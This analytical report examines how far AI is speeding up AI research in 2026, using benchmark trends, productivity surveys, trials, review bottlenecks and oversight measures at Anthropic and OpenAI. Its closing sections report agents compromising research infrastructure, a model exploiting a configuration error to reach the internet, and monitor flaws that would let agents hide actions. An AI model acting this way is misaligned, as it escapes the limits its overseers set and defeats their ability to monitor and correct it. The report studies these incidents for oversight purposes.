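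**General agentic skill.** A model that has learned to plan ahead and correct its own mistakes on tasks lasting weeks might also manage tasks lasting months. Time horizons would then grow faster and faster without any change in how people do research. One of Todd's readers objected that a junior programmer who can deliver a large feature in a few weeks can't necessarily plan and guide a project that takes years.

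Todd proposed a test based on METR's tasks. Past results on these tasks and on the AECI had moved together, so he inferred that Mythos Preview should have an 80% time horizon of about six hours, up from about one hour for Opus 4.6, and called this a key thing to watch. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, an increase of 1.6 doublings instead of the 2.6 needed to reach six hours. Todd had equated six hours with six months of progress in two, so the measured figure equates to a little under four months of progress in two. That is still faster than usual, but the lead over the normal pace is less than half of what he inferred from the index. METR tested an early version of the model, so the final version may have done better.

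AI assistance could explain the whole jump only if it had made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to triple the pace of progress. Todd doubted that it had, because the models available while Anthropic was building Mythos Preview gave far too little help, even by the researchers' own estimates.

### What the next models showed

These explanations imply different results for later models. If the cause reinforces itself, as AI-assisted research or growing agentic skill might, each new record should rise further above the old trend line. If the cause was a single large training run or a single discovery, later records should stay about the same distance above that line. Anthropic's later cards make it possible to compare these predictions with results.

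| Model | Date | AECI | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 158.9 | 5.8 points above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | | 1.0 point above, within the error |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | | on the line |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | above |

Staff had been using Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, so Opus 4.7 shows little about what Mythos Preview could contribute to research. It is better evidence about what caused the jump. If AI had sped up all of Anthropic's research, a second model finished at almost the same time should have gained from it too, but Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing. Opus 4.8 was also on the trend line, and Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance the company's frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

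Mythos 5, the next model to set a record, was the first test of whether the gains would compound. It gained 2.4 points in two months, or about 14 a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the trend line had "simply shifted up", and that this was inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next. The scores do look like a single jump followed by a return to the old pace.

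A milder acceleration is still possible, though. If the pace had doubled, Mythos 5 would have scored between 163 and 164, which is within its 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. The result does rule out the most dramatic reading of April's figures, a pace of 67 points a year, because Mythos 5 would then have reached 170.

One of Anthropic's older research tasks, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, shows a similar pattern. Earlier results depended on which processor each run used, so Anthropic repeated the test on identical hardware in June. The average speed-up nearly doubled from 31 times with Opus 4.6 to 61 times with Mythos Preview, then rose only slightly to 70 times with Mythos 5. But Opus 4.7, a smaller model than Mythos Preview, reached 51 times. Since it shared much of the gain, a new method seems a likelier explanation than model size.

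Opus 5 further weakened the case that model size explained the jump. It is smaller than the Mythos models, but it was the first Opus-class model to score above the old line, and its score is statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. The research advances may have spread through the company, or Anthropic may have used its larger models to help train Opus 5. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration but called the evidence inconclusive.

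Anthropic also keeps internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, and has published only some of them. In June, it wrote that these measures were "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of its overall pace. In July, it repeated the sentence without the word "well". It gave no figure either time, so it is hard to know how much the change means. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, states that the model's ability to speed up internal research is in line with current trends and that the model is well below the company's human researchers.

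If AI kept a company working at one and a half times its old pace for years, the company would be in a takeoff without meeting Anthropic's standard of a doubling. Anthropic may have been in about that position by October. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, and if AI caused most of it, AI alone would have raised the pace to between about 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one. That is consistent with Anthropic's statements that AI had not doubled its pace.

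The Mythos Preview jump probably accounts for part of METR's figure of 1.9. A jump of 5.8 points spread over a full year produces a slope ratio of about 1.4 even if nothing else changes. The rest would have to come from later models, including ones Anthropic had finished but not released. People could therefore have made the advance behind Mythos Preview, as Anthropic maintains, while AI did much more to speed up the work that followed.

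## How much AI speeds up researchers, and how much of that reaches AI progress

In spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Researchers there thought they were producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, and the company said its overall pace had not doubled. All three could be true, because AI progress speeds up much less than activity does.

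### Code, agent hours and experiments

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own systems. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, its programming agent. Code merged per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose eightfold by the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic considers the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

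If engineers now merge eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% is still 1.6 times what they used to merge, yet one employee reported writing no code at all for about five months. Much of that 20% is probably not handwritten. It includes some of Claude's code that Anthropic's tracking misses, as well as files that other software generates.

AI can also write a large share of code while raising output only slightly. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) examined the work of 160,097 developers and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but raised developers' output by only 3.6%. The study came out in January, so it covers weaker tools than the ones Anthropic's engineers had in May.

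By OpenAI's measure, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 workdays means 24.8 hours of running time, added up over all the agents, including those that other agents start. This ratio can't be converted into a number of extra researchers, because it counts running time rather than work done. An agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug adds a full workday, while one that does three days of a person's work in two hours adds a quarter of one.

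The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025. But OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown a lot, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than any of these figures.

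### From code to finished software

The best evidence on how much of the extra code becomes finished work comes from outside the AI companies. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

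| What developers produce | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks because people still have to turn the code into something they can release, and AI has sped up that work much less. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so more of one makes up for very little of the other. At that value, even unlimited code would raise the number of releases only up to a limit.

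Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a busy project, which would exaggerate the tool's effect. To check for this, the study ran the same comparison on coding tools without AI. It also looked at four app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in how much people used them. This gap between output and use may not apply to AI research, since a company can use a better training method it finds without having to win customers. The study also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, so 1.3 is not an estimate for Anthropic or OpenAI.

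Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times the code would mean for an Anthropic researcher. (He gives this as his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.) He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that their output depends equally on code and on everything else:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. But AI may use more lines than a person would for the same job. A rough estimate from one of METR's trials is 1.83 times as many. Adjusting for that would reduce the increase in code to a factor of 4.4 and the increase in output to about 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5.

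Kwa also tested the formula with other elasticities of substitution. The gain hardly changed, but at a low value of 0.3, close to the GitHub estimate, AI would have to make coding more than 100 times as fast, and researchers would now spend only 3.5% of their time on it, which he finds implausible. Either other work can substitute for coding more easily at Anthropic than on GitHub, or eight times as many lines contain far less than eight times as much useful code. The second seems quite likely, because on GitHub the multiple for lines was six times the multiple for commits.

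### What researchers report

Some estimates come from asking researchers how much more they produce with AI, rather than from counting code. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. A month earlier, according to Todd, the median for Claude Opus 4.6 had been two times. By October, staff were reporting about 12 times with the company's best internal model. The Indian Express describes this as double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before. METR saw these answers during its assessment of Anthropic and treated them as very weak evidence. Infobae reports that people gave them in informal Slack polls with little effort, and a gain in one person's output doesn't necessarily mean an equal gain for the company.

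METR (2026) ran a more careful survey of 349 engineers, researchers, academics and managers between February and April, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. In one version, METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would need to hire to replace them. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 times by March 2027.

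Even these lower figures may be too high. METR looked closely at the seven people who had claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how badly people had judged their own speed in METR's earlier research. But only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and few outsiders had access to a model as good as Mythos Preview, so researchers at Anthropic may have gained more than the people in this survey.

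### Trials with and without AI

The earlier research was a randomised trial by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

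The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it made the tasks take 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is out of date. The tools were much weaker than today's, and the developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. But their mistake about their own speed is still relevant. They were wrong by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done the work and had recorded their times.

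METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they might be assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. The trial was therefore missing many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR (2026) thought the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one but considered the data very weak evidence of how much larger.

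One solution is to give everyone the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

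This was a small pilot with a single task, and tasks with a clear score suit AI well. It also compared two models, so it didn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. Still, it allows a rough check on the polls. Fable 5 came out in June, the same month as Mythos 5. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5, the gain reported by Anthropic's staff rose from two times to about six, a threefold increase. The trial found a 1.8-fold increase over about the same period, on a task that should favor AI.

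### Why people overestimate their own gains

Much of the overestimate comes from what people choose to do once they have AI. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and changing code. A document takes an hour. A code change used to take five hours but takes one with AI. Her daily output therefore rises from four documents and 0.8 of a code change to four of each. There are three ways to calculate her gain.

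| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster could she do her old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.7 times |
| How much more valuable is her new day's work? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.2 times |
| How long would her new day's work have taken without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3 times |

The value calculation assumes that documents and code changes matter equally and that each is worth more when there is plenty of the other. Value is the relevant measure of how much AI adds to research. But when people estimate how much faster they work, they tend to imagine doing today's work by hand, which gives the highest figure, even though the engineer would never have spent 20 hours on four code changes without AI.

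METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", work that people do only because AI has made it take so little effort. One of Anthropic's examples seems to be a Cadillac task. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were surely useful, but nobody had been willing to spend four years on them, so they were presumably worth less to Anthropic than four years of an engineer's time.

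Anthropic's March poll tried to avoid this problem by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway. METR suspects that respondents to such surveys still think of their current work. Task choice also can't explain everything, because developers in the 2025 trial fixed their tasks in advance and still overestimated the speedup. People are probably bad at judging how long work they did with AI would have taken without it. METR suggests instead asking managers, who have to decide whether the spending on AI is worth it.

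### Amdahl's law

Even an accurate speed-up on particular tasks exaggerates the effect on the whole job, as with the ten-day project that still took six days once coding took no time. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows by how much:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original working time that AI speeds up, s is how many times faster that part becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole job. Suppose AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster. The other 40% takes as long as before, and the 60% shrinks to 6%. The job now takes 46% of the original time, so it runs about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the remaining 40% would still limit the speed-up to 2.5 times.

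| Share of the work AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is ten times faster | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 75% | 3.1 | 4 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |

Once AI is fast, extending it to more of a researcher's job saves much more time than making it faster. For researchers to get through their old work four times as fast, AI would have to do three quarters of it instantly, or about 83% of it ten times as fast. To get through it 12 times as fast, as the October polls suggest, AI would have to take over at least 92%. Todd guessed that Opus 4.6 could automate less than half of a researcher's work, which would limit the speedup to less than twofold.

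Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. For METR's engineer it gives a speedup of 1.7, the lowest of the three figures. She gets more value than that because she shifts her output toward code, where AI helps her most. Other researchers can also gain more than the law predicts by changing their mix of work, but only while the extra work is worth having. Anthropic has already reached one such limit, because its staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

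### From faster researchers to faster progress

If a researcher really produces four times as much, that figure already accounts for the slow parts of the job, so there is no need to apply Amdahl's law to it. But AI progress also needs computing power, which does not grow with researchers' output.

Instead of the fourfold gain that staff reported, Todd preferred an estimate of about 1.6 from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and calculated that this would speed up AI progress by about 1.2 times. Anthropic's estimate was that a fourfold gain would less than double the pace. These sound like opposing views, but a single formula reproduces both:

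pace of progress = (labour uplift)^0.4

With an exponent of 0.4, an uplift of 1.6 speeds up progress by a factor of 1.21, and an uplift of 4 speeds it up by a factor of 1.74. So Todd and Anthropic could agree about how labour turns into progress and differ only about how productive the researchers are. The exponent is an elasticity, meaning that with computing power fixed, 1% more research labour speeds up progress by about 0.4%. Nobody has measured it, and 0.4 is an illustration picked because it fits both statements. According to Kwa, Greenblatt has suggested it could be about 0.55.

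| Labour uplift | Pace with an exponent of 0.4 | Pace with an exponent of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent below 0.5. At 0.4, researchers would have to become 5.7 times as productive to double the pace of progress, compared with 3.5 times at 0.55. These low exponents don't reassure Kwa, because Anthropic's computing power is also growing and, he notes, a company could get close to automating all of its coding before it crossed a threshold set at a doubling.

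The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate researchers' productivity gain from METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR attributed about 80% of the 1.9-fold acceleration there to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, which would mean AI had multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7. AI would have had to make researchers about 3.8 times as productive to do this if the exponent is 0.4, or 2.6 times if it is 0.55. Researchers already had some help from AI in METR's comparison period, so the gain over working with no AI would be somewhat larger.

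An uplift of that size is well above Greenblatt's 1.6 but far below the 12 that staff reported in October. It also depends heavily on METR's estimate of the pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models. If 1.4 is right and AI's share is still 80%, an uplift of 1.6 to 2 would be enough to explain the pace, which is within the range that METR's survey found for the value of people's work.

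Estimates of the pace of AI progress rose during 2026. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's safety reports then put it at 1.5 or more, and later at about 1.7. METR then estimated 1.9. Todd's spring figure of 1.2 was therefore probably too low for the autumn. Better models may have raised the labour uplift, or progress may respond to labour more strongly than he assumed. We can't tell which from the pace alone, because either would raise it.

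The calculation also treats AI as something that makes people more productive. That still fairly described Anthropic in October, when its staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work. An agent that completed whole projects alone would instead add to the research staff, by an amount that depended on how many copies the company could afford to run.

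## Where people still direct and check the work

In 2026, people at the leading AI companies still chose what to research, stepped in when agents went wrong and checked at least some of the results. Faster coding does not speed up these steps, which probably partly explains why AI progress has sped up so little even though agents do so much. How long these steps stay slow depends on why people still do them.

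### Three reasons for keeping a person involved

A person may still do or check a step because the model lacks the skill, or because the model has the skill but nobody can yet trust its result without checking. Even when everyone trusts the result, a rule may still require a person's approval.

The team that wanted to save computing time by dropping problems its model already solved still has a person decide whether the filter goes into the main training run. If a model would decide badly, the company needs a better model before it can hand over the decision. If a model would decide well but nobody knows that, the company needs evidence, such as a record of the model's past decisions and their results. If company policy requires a person to sign off on every change to a main training run, that person will stay until the policy changes, and the company may have good reasons to keep it.

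A better model can supply the missing skill as soon as it is ready, but people cannot automatically trust it, because evidence about the old model may not apply. It can also lead to more rules. Outsiders often struggle to tell whether people are still involved because the model lacks skill, because they do not trust it, or because rules require it. A company's logs might record that someone approved a change without showing whether the approval was needed.

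### Choosing what to work on

OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its agents also devote very little of their output to high-level planning, but this is weaker evidence of human direction than it seems, because the share could stay tiny even if agents made all the decisions. An agent that writes ten thousand lines of code and then picks one idea out of twenty has spent almost all its output on the code, although the choice may matter more.

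Anthropic has tested on a small scale how well models choose the next step in research. It took 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

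Anthropic had picked those moments because the person chose poorly. In a separate set of 127 moments where the person's next move was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. A researcher can't know in advance which kind of moment it is. On these figures, the model would have the better idea more than half the time only if researchers chose poorly more than about two thirds of the time.

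Agents did better in a project where people had set the goal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, the experiment doesn't show that agents can choose a worthwhile goal.

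Researchers now get some of the help from agents that they used to get from colleagues. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers were probably more willing to trust agents with this than with choosing a research direction, because they can see whether the experiment now runs.

### Stepping in during long tasks

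In the first half of 2026, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI, by correcting the agent, redirecting it or taking over from it. Agents needed more of this help on more complex tasks. OpenAI's success rates include tasks that a person helped to complete, so they overstate how much the agents can finish alone.

Anthropic reports that its staff have stepped in less and less over the past year, even on the hardest problems. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if it needed no corrections.

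The two companies' figures aren't comparable. OpenAI sorts tasks by how long they would take a person, while Anthropic sorts them by how open-ended they are, and an open-ended problem can take little time. OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Anthropic uses a Claude model to judge success from the session, which could miss failures when a user gives up without correcting the mistake or finds it only after the session ends.

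Relying on people to correct agents can slow research even when each correction is brief. Suppose an agent goes wrong one hour into a six-hour task and the researcher checks on it every three hours. Fixing the problem takes her five minutes, but the agent has wasted two hours. If she checks every half hour, the agent wastes at most thirty minutes, but she interrupts her own work twelve times. With four agents, a setup that is becoming more common at OpenAI, checking each one every half hour would mean a check every seven or eight minutes.

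A researcher may intervene because she forgot to mention something or changed her mind, rather than because the model lacked a skill. But models often need steering because they misjudge their own work on long tasks, which a more capable model might do less often.

### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, a prototype measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes levels 3 and 4. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

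Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.) More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, full automation. Claude therefore did most of its work under close direction. Even when it led, a person wrote the prompt and supervised. The index doesn't show that Claude chose the direction of a quarter of Anthropic's research.

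The index measures how much work has reached level 4, so a rise from 1% to 26% in six months doesn't mean that Claude became 26 times as useful. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to it. Another modest improvement could produce a similar rise, or the remaining tasks could be much further below level 4.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from Slack messages and other work records. A model may overrate work done by its own family of models, but if it did so equally in both months, that alone could not explain such a large rise. A change in the records could explain more, because if employees started writing "Claude did this" in their messages, the rating would rise even if they worked exactly as before. People could check for this by rating a random sample of tasks themselves and watching some of the work as it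 happened.

The index measures who does the work, which is only indirect evidence about speed. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, nevertheless calls the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. If the tasks Claude led had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, Amdahl's law would limit the resulting speedup to about 1.35 times.

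Still, the index is an improvement on what outsiders had before. In January, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) described the evidence as dependent on whatever companies chose to release. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey gave little information about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions too coarse. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The index can at least show partial automation, because its scale has several levels.

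At level 5, the top of the scale, a system would find a problem, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. A company that requires a person to approve every deployment could never reach level 5, however good its models became. The index could then stop rising because of this approval rule, and it would look as if the models had stopped improving.

### Who reads the code

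Anthropic calls human code review a new bottleneck. It now has a Claude model check every proposed change to its code for bugs and security flaws before the change is merged. Anthropic ran the model on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service.

The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the result is good evidence that automated review adds something to human review, but poor evidence that it could replace human review. Suppose people catch 80 bugs out of 100 and the other 20 cause incidents. Claude would have caught about seven of those 20, but the analysis didn't measure how many of the 80 it would catch if people stopped reviewing the code. The old bugs were also mostly people's mistakes, and Claude might be worse at spotting errors in its own code, because whatever caused the error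 could also affect the review.

The most detailed account of what happens to review when AI writes most of the code comes from outside the AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached the target in ten months. By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

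| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount to read more than doubled. The figures imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Much of the additional human review was also cursory. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

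The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed almost flat, and so did the share that reversed an earlier change. Neither rate is good evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Unmerged work would have piled up if reviewers had been overwhelmed and the company had insisted on careful review, but it didn't pile up because the company let automated tools approve more of it. The evidence for the claim is that the load grew and people reviewed a smaller share of it. Even this only shows how much reviewers did, and they may have been able to do more.

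The flat reversal rates are more useful for judging what the company lost by reviewing less. He and colleagues read them as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and they probably are. But developers reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so the rate doesn't capture slow damage or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. The researchers could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

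Another possibility is that much of the old review had never caught anything important. In that case, people had been reading those changes out of habit or because a rule required it, and the company lost little by cutting the review. The flat rates are equally consistent with this explanation and with damage that has yet to appear.

### A queue that people cannot clear

Review becomes a bottleneck when changes arrive faster than people can read them. Suppose each reviewer receives eight changes a day and can read five properly. Either at least three of the eight go through without a person properly reading them, or the backlog grows by three a day. After 20 working days, that backlog would be 60 changes per reviewer, or twelve days of reading.

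If agents become twice as fast and submit sixteen changes a day, people can still read only five, so the other eleven (69%) would have to be merged unread. A company that merges only changes people have read would still merge five a day and gain nothing from the faster agents. To benefit, it would have to hire more reviewers, help them read faster or accept unread changes.

Code changes that nobody reads carry a special risk in AI research. A bug that takes down a website usually gets noticed quickly, but a bug in research code may change the results while everything keeps running. For example, an agent's change might accidentally add some test problems to the training data. The next experiment then shows a false gain, someone uses the method in the main training run, and the company may not discover the mistake for months. A change could also switch off a log that the security team relies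 on.

How often this happens depends on the error rate. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers, so 300 changes pass unread every day. If 1% of those changes contain a serious mistake that a reader would have caught, three such mistakes get through each day. An automated reviewer that caught a third of them would reduce that to two a day.

Review can also fail when people do it but trust the author too much. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers checked drafts with a true error rate of 30%. Reviewers who were told the real rate always looked something up, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the experimenters gave the rate as 3%, 29 of 40 reviews included no lookup at all, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases. The reviewers appear to have been language models following a prompt, so the percentages may not apply to people. The mistake was not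 due to a lack of skill, since every review in the experiment that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it.

The paper also gives a rule for when to stop reviewing a kind of work. If an error rate of q would be low enough to skip review, people should stop only after checking about 3/q pieces and finding no errors. If the true error rate were q, the chance of n clean checks in a row would be (1 − q)^n, which falls to about 5% when n is 3/q, so a clean run that long is unlikely unless the error rate is lower than q.

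Showing that a model's error rate is no higher than 1% takes 300 checks without an error, and showing that it is no higher than 0.1% takes 3,000. A single reviewer doing five checks a day would need 60 working days for the 300. By then, the company might have replaced the model and would have to start again, unless it had reason to think the new one was at least as reliable. Twenty reviewers could finish in three days, so trust in routine code changes may come fairly quickly. A company makes far fewer decisions about its main training runs, and could take years to accumulate 300.

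### The oversight gap

Reading code is one part of oversight, which *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines as understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it. The paper calls the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". It separately defines oversight capacity as how much oversight people could provide with the available staff, knowledge and tools. A company can have spare capacity and still leave a gap, because oversight takes time and money.

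If all eight changes in the invented queue need a reader and five get one, the gap is three. But if half of the changes are so simple that nobody needs to read them, a company that picks out the other four for reading has no gap, even though at least three of the eight (37.5%) still go unread. Measuring the gap therefore requires knowing which changes needed a reader, which can't be worked out from the share of unread code alone, including the 32% at the company that He and colleagues studied.

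Automation can widen or narrow the gap between how much checking the work needs and how much it gets. Agents can take over routine work and leave people more time for checking. Agents also keep detailed logs, and companies can monitor them continuously, which human employees wouldn't accept. But agents produce more work to check, and their results may be harder to understand. Chan and colleagues also warn that researchers who stop doing hands-on work could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. A company could easily miss this loss of oversight capacity because the number of reviewers would stay the same.

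Automated systems already do most of the monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 actions. A second system checks the work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person. Someone would have to read a random sample of the rest to find out whether 50 is enough.

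The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

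Chan and colleagues propose that companies look back at finished work and measure how often errors got past review. This would show most directly whether people can safely check less, but they rate it as the most laborious of their oversight measures for companies to collect. Anthropic's study of past incidents does some of this, but it covers only errors serious enough to cause an incident.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

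Safety rules delayed research at OpenAI in 2026 even where its models were capable of continuing it. On 20 July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. Computing power for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Until 6 August, most of the remaining computing power for experiments on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements.

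On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models started the week with only about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by a little over 2%. If they started with 100 units, they lost 59 and other models gained about 50. Since that gain was a 17.2% increase, the other models must have started with about 290.

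When chips move to another project, researchers may learn less from experiments on a weaker model, and OpenAI was presumably using Astra for those experiments because it expected to learn more that way. But the restriction mostly changed what OpenAI worked on. A rule that covers one class of models can delay those models a lot while hardly reducing how much research the company does. OpenAI similarly concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should also consider what restricted computing power is used for instead.

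In September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, internal use of the company's frontier models resumed on the same day. The pause had therefore delayed two parts of the loop, the training of new models and the research that staff do with the best existing ones.

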